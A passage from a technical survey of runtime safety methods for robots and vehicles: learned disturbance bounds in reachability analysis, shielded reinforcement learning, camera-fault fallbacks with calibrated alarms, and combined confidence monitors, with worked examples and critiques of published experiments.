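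- **Fixed parameters between updates.** A surprising reading shifts the expected disturbance but does not increase the uncertainty, which depends only on where the vehicle took its measurements. The system refits the parameters only when it computes a new bound.
- **No change over time.** The disturbance is a fixed function of the state. Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input when conditions change slowly, so that old data count for less.

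Switching on the fan violates the last assumption, because it changes the disturbance at the same altitude and speed. The successful flight therefore shows that the test can work when this assumption fails, but the stated probability does not apply in that case.

### A graded response compared with a yes-or-no monitor

A ModelPlex monitor for the same quadrotor would accept a push of 0.6 when the bound is 0.98. Its guarantee holds with certainty under the assumptions of its theorem, but the monitor fires only after the vehicle's behavior has departed from the model.

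The graded test allows earlier action but lacks this certainty. At 0.6, the bound is probably still correct, so the fallback probably still works as computed. The fallback can also steer the quadrotor into a smaller safe set, whereas the water tank had no safer level to move to because the pipe kept running at every level.

Retreating works only if the disturbance is weaker where the fallback takes the vehicle. Climbing away from the fan helped, but climbing would not help with a worn motor, which is just as weak at every altitude. The fallback also still uses a V computed with the rejected bound, so its choice of direction may be wrong.

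Designers have to choose the probability that the bound contains the disturbance and the threshold for rejecting the bound. Raising the probability from 95% towards 100% widens the bound and may leave no safe set. If the threshold is close to the chosen probability, minor deviations trigger the fallback, and if it is far below, the disturbance may leave the bound before the fallback acts.

False alarms occur. In the simulations in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021), measurement noise alone sometimes shrank the safe set. An upward push also lowers confidence as much as a downward one. When the researchers simulated a fan below the quadrotor, it retreated from the floor, then resumed its low flight after learning that the wind was pushing it away from the floor.

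### Faster updates

The quadrotor retreats only until the system has solved the game for the new bound. Solving the game on a grid is slow. A fuller quadrotor model has ten state variables, and 50 grid points for each gives nearly 10¹⁷ points in total. Herbert and colleagues split the model into three smaller ones, started each update from the previous solution, and used a coarse grid before a fine one. With splitting alone, an update took about three hours, and the other two steps reduced that to about two minutes. In a full simulation with wind, updates took 207 seconds on average, and the quadrotor stayed in a smaller safe set during each update.

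For the two-variable model, an update took 0.71 seconds instead of 2.43. This made little difference in flight, because collecting data and fitting the Gaussian process took most of the time.

In *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) treat the disturbance bound as an extra state variable and compute a family of safe sets in advance. When the bound changes during operation, the system looks up the matching set instead of solving the game.

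This is fast, but each set assumes that its bound will continue to hold. The vehicle in the earlier example, falling at 2 metres per second from an altitude of 1 metre, is safe with a bound of 1.5. If it then enters stronger wind and switches to the set for 2.5, it is already outside that set. In *From Space to Time*, Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025) show how often this happens. They simulated a drone flying between buildings, with wind that grew stronger towards the ground, and ran each method on 50 flights.

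| Method | Flights with a safety violation | Average closest distance to the goals |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest wind assumed everywhere | 0% | 1.95 |
| Switching between precomputed bounds | 96% | 1.09 |
| Accounting for how fast the wind changes, grid solution | 2% | 0.78 |
| Accounting for how fast the wind changes, neural network | 34% | 1.02 |

The drone that assumed the strongest wind often failed to leave its starting region. The researchers' own method, in the last two rows, needs a refuge where the drone is safe in any wind, such as the open air above the buildings. It estimates the current disturbance and how fast it is increasing, then calculates how long the disturbance will take to reach its maximum. If the maximum is 2, the current value is 0.5 and the increase is 0.5 per second, the drone has three seconds. The method keeps the drone in states from which it can reach the refuge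 in that time.

On real drones, the neural-network version completed five flights safely, while the switching method crashed in four of five. The researchers imitated wind by adding disturbances to the position data instead of using fans. The method also requires knowing the maximum disturbance in advance. The neural network's high violation rate in simulation came largely from errors in its learned V.

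In *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026) update the safety calculation during flight. They start from an approximate V, which may be unsafe, and correct it by solving the game from there. A faster variant updates only the parts of V that need it. They prove that both methods recover a safe V for any disturbance within a known bound, and report that ground robots and quadcopters adapted to new obstacles and wind. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) sets the game inside a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next. The disturbance may alter the network's predictions within limits calibrated from data.

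*LBA-CBF* (2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a direct search. Its safety filter compares 250,000 candidate combinations of horizontal forces with the vehicle's recent motion and plans with the ones that fit best. The filter kept a real quadrotor safe around an obstacle while a payload swinging below it kept changing the disturbance. The candidates for wind only cover forces of up to 0.2 newtons in each direction, so a stronger gust would match none of them.

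## Reinforcement learning agents: acting when the model no longer fits

When measurements contradicted its disturbance bound, the quadrotor retreated to a height where the bound still seemed right. A learning agent could instead try actions the proof does not cover, because once the model is wrong, the proof no longer justifies forbidding any action. Three papers published between 2018 and 2025, all co-written by Platzer, differ on what a shielded agent should do at that point.

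### Justified speculative control

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, proposed *justified speculative control*. It starts from the fact that a verified controller usually permits several actions in a state and leaves open which is best. Reinforcement learning makes that choice. The agent uses the model monitor and the controller monitor that ModelPlex derives from the safety proof:

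```
repeat until the task ends:
    if the model monitor accepts the last transition:
        choose among the actions that the controller monitor permits
    else:
        choose among all actions
    act, observe the new state and the reward, and learn from them
```

The first branch needs at least one permitted action in every state, which somebody has to prove separately.

The safety theorem applies to an *accurately modelled* environment, one where the real response to any action the verified controller could have taken is a run of the model's plant. Every state the agent reaches is then safe, even early in training when its choices are poor. The proof is the usual induction over the invariant, and it works for any learning algorithm because the monitors only restrict which actions the agent can choose.

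The theorem does not cover the `else` branch, which an agent in an accurately modelled environment should never enter. But this holds only if the model monitor accepts every transition that fits the model, a condition the theorem does not state. ModelPlex monitors can raise false alarms, as Fulton and Platzer mention, and here a false alarm lifts every restriction instead of triggering a verified fallback. Ordinary sensor noise could let an agent accelerate towards a wall even when the model describes the environment correctly.

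### Does a failed model justify an unproved action?

The argument for speculation is that the controller monitor's list of safe actions depends on the plant's equations. If an observation contradicts the equations, the listed actions are no longer known to be safe, and restricting the agent to them may do harm.

When the environment departs from the verified model, an action that the controller monitor forbids is sometimes the right one. Suppose a water tank's valves are wired the wrong way round, so that an order to drain fills the tank and an order to fill drains it. When the tank is full, the monitor permits only draining or doing nothing, so only the forbidden order to fill would lower the level.

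Most departures in the earlier cases were milder. With an unmodelled pipe running, draining the tank was still the best action, and on the wet road braking still slowed the car, though less than predicted. An alarm shows that the model is wrong but not which part is wrong. If the agent is then allowed to take any action, the proof no longer gives it a reason to brake, but it also has no evidence in favour of an unproved action. It could gather that evidence by trial and error, but a car ten metres from a wall has time for only one attempt.

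The return to normal operation is also a weak point. The algorithm checks only the latest transition, so it restores the restrictions as soon as one cycle fits the model again. By then the state may violate the invariant, and the proof does not cover what happens next. When the model rarely fits, as in Prebet and colleagues' highway simulator, the algorithm hardly restricts the agent at all.

Fulton and Platzer also tried a variant that replaces the monitor's yes-or-no output with a distance from the model and rewards the agent for reducing that distance while it speculates. For the tank, a natural distance is the gap between the measured level and the predicted level, x + f⁺t⁺.

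Whether reducing the discrepancy makes the agent safer depends on how the environment departs from the model. The quadrotor's unexplained force was strongest near the floor, so an agent that reduced the discrepancy would have climbed, which was the right response. On the wet road, the discrepancy appears when the car brakes, and a coasting car matches its prediction exactly. If the distance is the prediction error, the agent therefore earns more reward by releasing the brakes. Coasting fits the model, so the restrictions return, and near the wall they permit only braking. Braking contradicts the model again, so an agent that had learned to maximize this reward would brake only in every other cycle.

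### The cruise-control experiments

The test was a simulated car following another. Let r be the gap between the cars and w its rate of change, which is negative when the gap is closing. The model, with a clock reset added, is

```
ctrl   =    a := A
         ∪  ( ?( r + wT − BT²/2 ≥ (w − BT)²/(2A) );  a := −B )
         ∪  ( ?( w = 0 );  a := 0 )
plant  =  t := 0;  { r′ = w,  w′ = a,  t′ = 1  &  t ≤ T }
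```

The following car may always drop back at rate A. It may close in at rate B if, after T seconds of doing so, it could still drop back in time, and it may hold its distance if the gap is steady. (The published model lacks the reset. Taken literally, its runs all end once the clock reaches T, so the proof would cover a single cycle's worth of driving. This is probably a slip in the printing.)

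Fulton and Platzer used Q-learning, which stores an estimate of the future reward from each action in each state. After training, they ran the learned policy from 12,848 starting states and counted the outcomes. To make the environment depart from the model, they shortened the gap by 2 units with 5% probability. The table shows the results after 100,000 training steps.

| Environment | Agent | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
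|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the model | Justified speculative control | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Fits the model | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Random jumps | Justified speculative control | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Random jumps | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The theorem predicts the zero in the first row. The other results are less impressive than they look. The shielded agent lost the lead car from 96% of the starting states. According to the article's text, this was fewer than for ordinary Q-learning, but the table shows more than five times as many. Ordinary Q-learning was also a weak baseline because it had barely learned to drive. It crashed from 82% of the states, compared with 83% after only 1,000 steps.

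Fulton and Platzer attribute the five crashes to the injected errors, and some crashes of this kind are unavoidable. If the car brakes at A = 5 metres per second squared and the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, it needs 10 metres to avoid a collision. If the gap jumps from 11 metres to 9, the car hits the other car at about 3 metres per second, whatever the agent has learned.

These jumps are also a mild test of speculation, because the equations hold again after each one. The agent is free to leave the proved actions for only one cycle, whereas weak brakes would cause departures from the model in cycle after cycle. The variant with the distance signal crashed from slightly fewer states: 2 instead of 3 with a perturbation of 5%, 16 instead of 18 with 25%, and 34 instead of 41 with 50%. The paper doesn't report variation between training runs, so differences this small may be due to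 chance.

### Several models, each with its own proof

A year later, Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single model with a set. Each model in the set has its own safety proof and its own monitors. In every cycle, the agent

1. discards every model whose monitor rejects the last transition,
2. finds the actions that all the remaining models permit,
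3. chooses one of these, and learns from the result.

Proving a dozen models safe by hand would be slow, so the set comes from *verification-preserving model updates*. A KeYmaera X proof can be written as a script that rebuilds it step by step. An update takes a model and its script, and returns a changed model and a changed script that proves the new model safe. For the tank, an update might turn x′ = f into x′ = f + d, with d between −δ and δ. It must then lower the controller's limit from (m − x)/ε to (m − x)/ε − δ and adjust the script to match.

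The paper's library contains updates that

- replace a symbol, such as a car's braking force, with a measured value,
- replace a worst-case bound with a closer approximation and prove that it is still a bound,
- add a disturbance to the equations,
- let a stationary obstacle move in a circle, and make the controller keep clear of the whole circle,
- learn linear equations from recorded data, then derive a controller and a proof without any initial model.

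These updates revise a model's differential equations and control rules in different ways. The equations are a guess about the world, and data can suggest a new one. The control rules are deduced from the equations and the safety condition. Computing both takes time, so designers apply the updates before the system runs.

### A lead car that brakes harder than expected

Suppose two models describe a car in front. In the mild-braking model, it never brakes harder than 3 metres per second squared, and in the hard-braking model it can brake at up to 6. Both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. The following car has a control cycle of 0.1 seconds, accelerates at up to 2 metres per second squared, and can count on braking at only 3. By the safe-distance formula from the automated driving section, it needs about 3.4 metres under the mild-braking model and 36.7 metres under the hard-braking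 one. Until one of the models is ruled out, it has to keep 36.7 metres.

The lead car's speed now drops by 0.5 metres per second in 0.1 seconds, a deceleration of 5 m/s². This contradicts the mild-braking model, so the agent discards it. The hard-braking model remains, and the following car already has the room that model requires.

An agent with only the mild-braking model could have been 4 metres behind the lead car at that moment. Justified speculative control would then have allowed it to take any action, but none would have prevented a collision, because the lead car stops within 40 metres and the agent needs nearly 70.

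The example also shows that discarding models makes an agent less cautious only if the models make incompatible predictions. The hard-braking model allows everything the mild-braking model allows, so no observation can contradict the hard-braking model and leave the mild-braking one. The following car can therefore never reduce its distance, however gently the lead car drives.

In the paper's cruise-control test, the actual acceleration is an unknown multiple p of the acceleration the agent orders. Suppose p is either 0.5 or 1, the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, and full braking would give 5 metres per second squared at p = 1. The agent first has to assume p = 0.5 and keep a gap of 20 metres. After 0.1 seconds of full braking, the car's speed has changed by 0.25 metres per second if p = 0.5, or by 0.5 metres per second if p = 1. If the change is 0.5, the agent rules out p = 0.5 and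 needs only 10 metres.

An active version of the algorithm also seeks out such evidence by sometimes choosing an action for which the remaining models predict different results. Fulton and Platzer prove that the probability of a wrong model remaining tends to zero if, in every state and for each wrong model, some action that all the models permit would rule it out.

Without that condition, the agent may never identify the correct model. In the paper's counterexample, the agent can set x to 0 or 1 only once, at the start, and the candidate equations are x′ = 0, x′ = 5 and x′ = x. If the correct equation is x′ = 0, starting from 1 rules out both wrong equations, but starting from 0 rules out only x′ = 5, because x′ = x also keeps x at 0. An agent that only needs to eliminate one model may start from 0, and it cannot set x again to eliminate x′ = x.

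### The accurate-model condition

The safety theorem for off-model learning again concludes that every state the agent reaches is safe. It mainly requires at least one model in the initial set to be accurate, in the sense defined for justified speculative control, but the agent does not have to know which one. An accurate model's monitor accepts every transition, so the agent never discards that model and takes only actions that the model permits and its proof covers.

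The theorem also assumes that the remaining models always have a permitted action in common. This may not hold if one model requires the car to brake for a pedestrian and another forbids braking because a lorry is close behind.

False alarms do even more harm than in the earlier method, because the agent never restores a model it has discarded. The noisy aircraft monitor raised a false alarm in about one of every five normal cycles. If the alarms were independent, an agent with that rate would discard the accurate model within ten cycles nearly 90% of the time. The theorem therefore depends on monitors never rejecting a transition the accurate model allows, but the paper's definition of a monitor does not require this.

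Fulton and Platzer compared the two methods on the cruise-control task with the unknown multiple p, which stayed constant within an episode but could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes of at most 100 steps, off-model learning had no crashes, 204 fewer than justified speculative control, and earned more reward. Its set of models covered the true value of p, so the experiment met the theorem's main condition. (The researchers translated the monitors into Python by hand and note that VeriPhy could remove this source of error.)

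In a second task, a car had to cross an intersection where there was another car, then pass a pedestrian near a crossing who might stay on the pavement or step into the road. The agent restored the full set of models at the start of each part. This is safe if every possible end state of one part is a safe starting state for the next.

When no model in the set is accurate, the outcome depends on how long the data take to show it. Suppose the lead car can brake at 8 metres per second squared. Until it brakes that hard, its behaviour may fit both models, and the following car keeps a gap of 36.7 metres when it needs 45. If the lead car then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the follower hits it at about 7 metres per second in the worst case.

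That one observation also contradicts both models, so the set is empty. The published algorithm allows the actions that every remaining model permits, so when no models remain, it allows every action. The agent is then as unrestricted as a speculating one, and it stays that way longer because justified speculative control restores the restrictions once the world fits the model again, while off-model learning has no models left until something restarts it. Designers could add a fallback controller for this case, but the theorem would not cover that controller either.

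### Adaptive shielding: one proof with unknown quantities

A finite set of models cannot cover every possible value of an unknown quantity, and discarding a model after one contradiction requires exact measurements. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by representing the unknown quantity as a symbol in the proof. The controller may use only bounds on that quantity, which the system tightens as it collects noisy measurements.

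One of their examples is a train that has to stop before a fixed point on a track of unknown slope:

```
plant  =  t := 0;  { x′ = v,  v′ = a + f(x),  t′ = 1  &  t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0 }
```

The unknown function f(x) is the extra acceleration from the slope at position x, positive when the train is going downhill. The designers assume that f never exceeds a known F and changes by at most k per metre of track. If the brakes provide a deceleration of B and only F is known, a train at speed v must allow a stopping distance of v²/(2(B − F)). If a smaller bound on f is known for the track ahead, it can replace F.

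A single proof in KeYmaera X covers every function f that satisfies these assumptions. The designers also prove that a tighter bound can only make the invariant easier to satisfy, so new knowledge never turns a safe state into an unsafe one. The tool generated 32 statements to prove for the four case studies. KeYmaera X could prove 27 of them with little or no help, and an experienced user can prove the others in under an hour.

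**From measurements to a bound.** At position xᵢ, the train measures ωᵢ = f(xᵢ) − ηᵢ, where ηᵢ is random noise with standard deviation σ. Since the slope changes by at most k per metre,

```
f(x)  ≤  ωᵢ + k·|x − xᵢ| + ηᵢ
```

Nobody knows ηᵢ, but for Gaussian noise it exceeds zσ only with a small probability ε, where z depends on ε. Averaging n independent measurements reduces the noise and gives

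```
f(x)  ≤  average of ( ωᵢ + k·|x − xᵢ| )  +  zσ/√n
```

with a probability of at least 1 − ε. Suppose σ is 1 metre per second squared, ε is 10⁻⁸ (so z is about 5.6), and the measurements average 0.5. The slope changes so slowly that the term with k hardly matters. The train travels at 30 metres per second with B = 4 and F = 2.5.

| Measurements | Bound on f | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 300 m |
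| 1 | 6.1, so the train keeps 2.5 | 300 m |
| 25 | 1.6 | 189 m |
| 100 | 1.1 | 153 m |

On a track whose slope changes quickly, a few recent measurements give a better bound than many older ones. The formula also works with unequal weights. An *inference policy* decides when to compute a new bound, how to weight the measurements and which ε to use. The agent can learn this policy, because a poor choice only makes the bound looser.

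This holds only if the policy has no access to the measured values. Otherwise, an agent with 100 readings to choose from could use only the lowest in order to go faster, which would raise the probability of a false bound from 10⁻⁸ to about 10⁻⁶. For the same reason, the system uses each measurement in only one cycle. The train's actions depend on its earlier measurements, so if it could reuse them, its later choice among them could depend on their values.

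The designers start by setting a failure budget, the total probability of failure they will allow. Each new bound uses up its ε, the probability that the bound is false, and the system skips any calculation that would exceed the budget. A budget of 10⁻⁷ allows ten bounds with an ε of 10⁻⁸ each. After that, the train stops tightening its bounds but continues safely with the ones it has. The probability that at least one bound is false is at most the sum of the ε values, so it stays within the budget.

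In each cycle, the system updates the bounds, inserts them into the controller monitor and checks the agent's proposed action. If the action fails the check, a fallback policy chooses another. The designers have to prove that the controller permits at least one action wherever the invariant and the bounds hold, and the proof generally identifies such an action (full braking, for the train).

By the theorem, an entire run is safe with probability at least 1 minus the budget if the environment is *compatible*. This condition extends the accurate-model condition to models with unknowns. Some fixed choice of the unknowns must satisfy the assumptions and explain every transition, and the measurement noise must have the stated distribution.

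### Trains, a bridge and an approaching aircraft

Feng and colleagues trained agents on four simulated tasks. Two involved trains, one that always ran on the same hilly track and one that had a new track in every episode. In the third, a robot had to find a bridge over a river in the dark, using a lamp that lit the bridge only from within 5 metres. In the fourth, an aircraft had to avoid another that might or might not be following collision-avoidance rules.

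They compared the adaptive shield with a fixed shield and with no shield. The agent with the fixed shield also received the inferred bounds, but the shield's monitor did not use them. The table gives the average reward after training, over three training runs. The second train appears twice, with different tracks and sensors.

| Task | No shield | Fixed shield | Adaptive shield | Training crashes without a shield |
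|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train, one track | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train, fast-changing slopes, precise sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train, slow-changing slopes, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot and bridge | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Two aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither kind of shielded agent crashed in these runs. The adaptive shield recovered much of the reward lost under the fixed one. The robot could not cross the river with the fixed shield, because that shield's uncertainty about the bridge never fell far enough to allow it. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it had measured the bridge's position. Shielding took between 2.5% and 14.3% of the training time.

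The learned inference policy did well, scoring 9.1 with both the precise and the noisy sensor. With the precise sensor, computing a new bound at every step was better, scoring 9.6, while computing one every 20 steps scored 8.5. With the noisy sensor, both fixed schedules did worse than the learned policy, scoring 6.4 when the bound was computed at every step and 8.7 when it was computed every 20 steps.

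The choice of statistical inequality mattered more for the train on one track, where the noise was uniform and so the exact formula for Gaussian noise did not apply. Hoeffding's inequality gave the 7.0 in the table, while the looser Chebyshev inequality gave 5.4, no better than the fixed shield.

Training lasted only thousands of episodes, so a run without crashes cannot confirm a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per episode. The runs with larger budgets are more informative. With a budget of 0.1 per episode, the train with the noisy sensor crashed 124 times on average over at least 4,000 training episodes, where the theorem would have allowed 400 crashes or more. With a budget of 10⁻³, there was one crash across three training runs, and with 10⁻⁵ there were none.

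In the aircraft task, the agent may manoeuvre less sharply if it can establish that the other pilot is following the rules. It receives two pieces of evidence, a radio call and the other aircraft's path, and each wrongly indicates compliance with a probability of 10⁻⁴. With an error budget of 10⁻⁷, the agent needs both, because multiplying the two probabilities gives a 10⁻⁸ chance that both are wrong. With a budget of 10⁻³, one is enough, and the reward rises from 6.6 to 8.9. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the two errors are independent. A pilot who answers the radio, flies correctly for ten seconds and then becomes confused would produce both errors at once.

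### When the unknowns change

All four simulated environments satisfied their shields' assumptions by construction, so the experiments do not show what happens when an environment violates them. The design suggests that an adaptive shield would not detect the violation. The shield consists of the inference module, the controller monitor and the fallback policy. It has no model monitor, so no component compares the train's motion with the plant's equations.

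In another of the paper's train models, the actual acceleration is θ times the commanded one plus a constant, and θ is unknown but fixed. Suppose the constant is zero and measurements have established that θ is at least 0.9. With a braking command of B = 4 metres per second squared, the train needs 125 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. The rails then ice over and θ falls to 0.6. New measurements would support only a lower bound of 0.6 or less, but the algorithm replaces a bound only with a tighter one, so it keeps 0.9. The train starts braking 125 metres before the end of its permitted track and is still moving at about 17 metres per second when it reaches the end.

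It at least brakes. Both earlier methods can end up permitting every action after a contradiction, while an adaptive shield keeps enforcing rules that are now too lax.

The contradiction would also be fairly easy to detect. Enough measurements on the icy rails would give an upper bound on θ of, say, 0.7, which is below the lower bound of 0.9, so no value of θ satisfies both. The published algorithm does not compare the two bounds. Even if it did, the designers would still have to decide what the train should do next, and without a valid lower bound on θ, no stopping distance is certain to be long enough.

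## Camera-based perception: when the monitor's own inputs are wrong

In the adaptive shield's train example, the designers knew the distribution of the noise in the track measurements, and the aircraft monitor's sensor had an error of at most Δ. Camera-based perception has neither a known noise distribution nor an error bound. A neural network has to estimate a position or distance from each image, and its error depends on how closely the image resembles its training images.

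Suppose the car from the Simplex section drives towards the wall at a steady 10 metres per second, and low sun makes its network overestimate the distance to the wall by 5 metres. The decision module triggers braking when the reported distance falls to 11.4 metres. The wall is actually 6.4 metres away by then, and the car needs 10 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at 6 metres per second. A model monitor would raise no alarm, just as it raised none in the aircraft encounter when the speed sensor had a constant error.

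Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) explain in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* that engineers cannot simply look up a bound on perception errors, because nobody can derive from first principles how a scene produces the pixels of an image. Some researchers learn how a network's error varies with the robot's position, but this works only while the same position keeps producing the same image, so it fails when the weather changes. In one demonstration, a network trained only on clear mornings guided a simulated aircraft along a runway. Rain began after 20 seconds, the network's estimates degraded immediately, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs.

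An error bound wide enough to cover rain would be useless because this aircraft has to stay within 6 metres of the centre line. If its position estimate could be 6 metres off, almost no estimate would confirm that it was on the runway.

### A fallback that does not need the camera

Sinha and colleagues set a narrow bound on the network's error in normal conditions and use an alarm to detect when the network exceeds it. For the aircraft, they allow errors of up to 1.3 metres in the distance from the centre line and 7 degrees in the heading, and they call anything larger a perception fault. Choosing this bound involves the same trade-off as for the water tank.

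Their controller uses model predictive control (MPC). At every time step, a computer uses a model of the machine to plan the next several commands, then sends only the first. In fallback-safe MPC, the computer makes two plans at once, one for the task and one for an emergency. The emergency plan may use only measurements that stay accurate when the network fails, such as the aircraft's speed. It must end in a *recovery set*, a set of safe states in which the machine can remain without the camera. For the aircraft, these are the states in which it has stopped on the runway.

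With a planning horizon of T steps, the two plans have to satisfy

```
steps 0 to T    every state the emergency plan could lead to is safe
step T + 1      every state it could lead to is in the recovery set
step 0          both plans begin with the same command
```

"Could lead to" covers every disturbance in the model and every perception error within the bound. Because the first command is the same in both plans, the machine has already begun the emergency plan when the next image arrives. If the alarm sounds then, the machine carries out the rest of the emergency plan, which the computer calculated from the last good estimate. Black-Box Simplex also keeps a checked plan in memory, but assumes that the decision module has accurate enough information about the state to check the plan.

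Suppose the network estimates that the aircraft is 4 metres from the centre line, and braking to a stop could carry it another 0.6 metres sideways. If the estimate is wrong by at most 1.3 metres, the true distance is at most 5.3 metres, so the aircraft stops within 5.9 metres of the centre line and the emergency plan is acceptable. If the estimate is wrong by 1.8 metres, the aircraft could stop 6.4 metres from the centre line, off the runway.

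The safety theorem excludes this case by assumption. It states that the machine stays within its safety limits at all times if the first planning problem has a solution, no alarm sounds at the first step, and the perception error stays within the bound at every step before the alarm. An alarm in the same step as the first fault is early enough, but if it comes one step later, the computer has already planned from a wrong position and the theorem no longer guarantees safety.

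### Calibrating the alarm

The alarm uses an anomaly score, which tends to be high for unfamiliar images. For the aircraft, the score comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, but a bad reconstruction does not prove that the position estimate is wrong. Sinha and colleagues therefore set the threshold from recorded faults using *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that does not assume the data follow a particular distribution.

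They first run the system under a supervisor that has access to the true position and triggers the fallback at the first fault. From each run with a fault, they keep the anomaly score at that moment. With n recorded scores and a chosen tolerance δ, the rule is

```
q  =  (number of recorded scores above the current score + 1) / (n + 1)

sound the alarm if  q ≤ 1 − δ
```

With n = 49 recorded faults and δ = 0.08, the alarm sounds whenever the current score exceeds the fourth-lowest recorded score. (The full rule also breaks ties at random.) If the next fault comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 50 places in the ranking. The alarm misses the fault only if its score falls in the lowest four places, which has a probability of 8%. The published bound on the miss rate is slightly looser, at δ + 1/(n + 1), or 10% here.

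Scores within a run depend on each other, which usually makes it hard to give a guarantee for the whole run. Keeping one score per run avoids this problem because the runs are independent and the theorem only requires the alarm to sound by the first fault.

The bound limits missed faults but not false alarms. If the score were unrelated to the network's errors, the miss rate would still be 8%, but the alarm would sound for about 92% of ordinary images. With too few recorded faults, the alarm sounds all the time. A total miss rate of 5%, for example, requires at least 20 recorded faults.

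The larger problem is that conditions can change between calibration and use. Sinha and colleagues add a term to the bound for the difference between the fault distributions in calibration and in use, and note that nobody can bound this term tightly without further assumptions. If the calibration runs included rain and snow but the aircraft then encounters smoke, the term could be close to 1, and the bound would guarantee almost nothing.

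### Tests on a drone and a runway

The first tests used a simulated drone whose position estimate was normally within a box 10 centimetres wide. After a fault, the estimate was a random position up to 10 metres away in each direction. When the fault occurred during a landing, fallback-safe MPC abandoned the landing and flew away, while a controller that assumed reliable vision crashed. In another test, the drone had to cross a road without landing on it. Fallback-safe MPC kept an emergency landing on the near side available, slowed down, and crossed once it had found a plan for landing on the far side. A controller that began to look for a landing place only after the fault came down on the road. These tests evaluate only the planning, because the alarm was perfect by construction.

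The aircraft tests used the flight simulator X-Plane 11 and a calibrated alarm. The perception network was trained on 40,000 images, but calibrating the alarm took only 100 runs. In 900 further runs with the same mix of weather, the miss rate stayed below its bound at every tolerance tested. False alarms were close to zero for tolerances down to 5%. At a tolerance of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. At this tolerance, over 80% of the runs in which the fallback stopped the aircraft would otherwise have ended in failure.

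In the remaining interrupted runs, the aircraft would have stayed safe without the interruption, because an error can exceed the bound without causing an accident. Even in these runs, the method does not allow a return to normal operation after an alarm.

### Combining confidence in several assumptions

This alarm checks only one assumption, the perception error bound, but a safety proof usually depends on several. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) monitors each assumption separately and combines the monitors' outputs into one probability that the proof applies.

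One method is to first verify the system and write down which assumptions are sufficient for safety, for example "the system started in a verified state and the measurements fit the equations of motion". The next step is to build a monitor for each assumption that outputs a probability, and to correct it with recorded data until it is calibrated, meaning that the assumption holds 80% of the time when the monitor outputs 0.8. The last step is to combine the outputs according to the logic of the proof.

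If the proof needs both assumptions and the monitors output 0.9 and 0.8, multiplying gives 0.72. If the second output drops to 0.2, the product falls to 0.18. An equally weighted average would still be 0.55, although one of the assumptions has probably failed. For redundant sensors, where one working sensor is enough, the combined probability for 0.9 and 0.8 is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98.

These formulas treat the assumptions as independent. Ruchkin and colleagues consider this cautious unless the assumptions can fail from a common cause, but the effect depends on how the proof combines them. Suppose two assumptions each hold with probability 0.8 and always fail together. If the proof needs both, the true probability is 0.8 and the product gives 0.64, a safe underestimate. If the proof needs only one, the true probability is still 0.8, but the formula gives 0.96. Two cameras behind the same dirty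 windscreen are an example of this dangerous case.

Ruchkin and colleagues prove that the combined monitor overstates the chance of safety by no more than it overstates the chance that the assumptions hold, because the system is always safe when they hold. Their bound on the second overstatement is loose, allowing the product of the two monitors' outputs to be too high by 0.25 even when both monitors are perfectly calibrated.

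The experiments used a simulated car that has to climb a hill and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, both with neural-network controllers. The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety, averaged over 20 rounds of cross-validation. The average error is the average gap between the monitor's stated confidence and the share of safe outcomes. The overestimate is the largest amount by which confidence exceeded that share in any of ten bands, and a negative value means the monitor was too cautious in every band.

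| Monitor | Car: average error | Car: overestimate | Underwater: average error | Underwater: overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assumption alone | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.111 | 0.316 |
| Second assumption alone | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.239 | 0.317 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.107 | 0.184 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.467 | 0.188 | 0.417 |
| Square of the product | 0.213 | 0.175 | 0.239 | −0.044 |
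| Logistic regression | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.079 | 0.143 |

The car's first monitor had an average error of 0.021 for its own assumption but 0.285 for safety, because safety also depended on the other assumption. Compared with using the better single monitor, multiplying the two monitors' outputs roughly halved the error for the car but barely changed it for the underwater vehicle. Logistic regression did best overall, but it needs recordings of both monitors running together, whereas engineers can calibrate the monitors separately if they multiply the outputs. An overestimate of 0.18 is still large when deciding whether to trust a safety proof.

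### A detector with provable limits

Another approach is to check the neural network with a simpler detector whose limits engineers can prove. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines four fatal crashes of partly automated cars for which investigation reports are public. In three, the system had not detected a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, it kept reclassifying a pedestrian and so ignored her.

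Detecting an obstacle is enough to avoid a collision, so Perception Simplex leaves classification to the neural network. Its verified layer uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams at many angles. For each direction, a geometric algorithm starts with the lowest beam, which it assumes has hit the ground, and works upwards. It marks an obstacle where the slope between successive points changes by more than 10 degrees. If the neural network has missed an obstacle that the car could hit, the verified layer stops the car.

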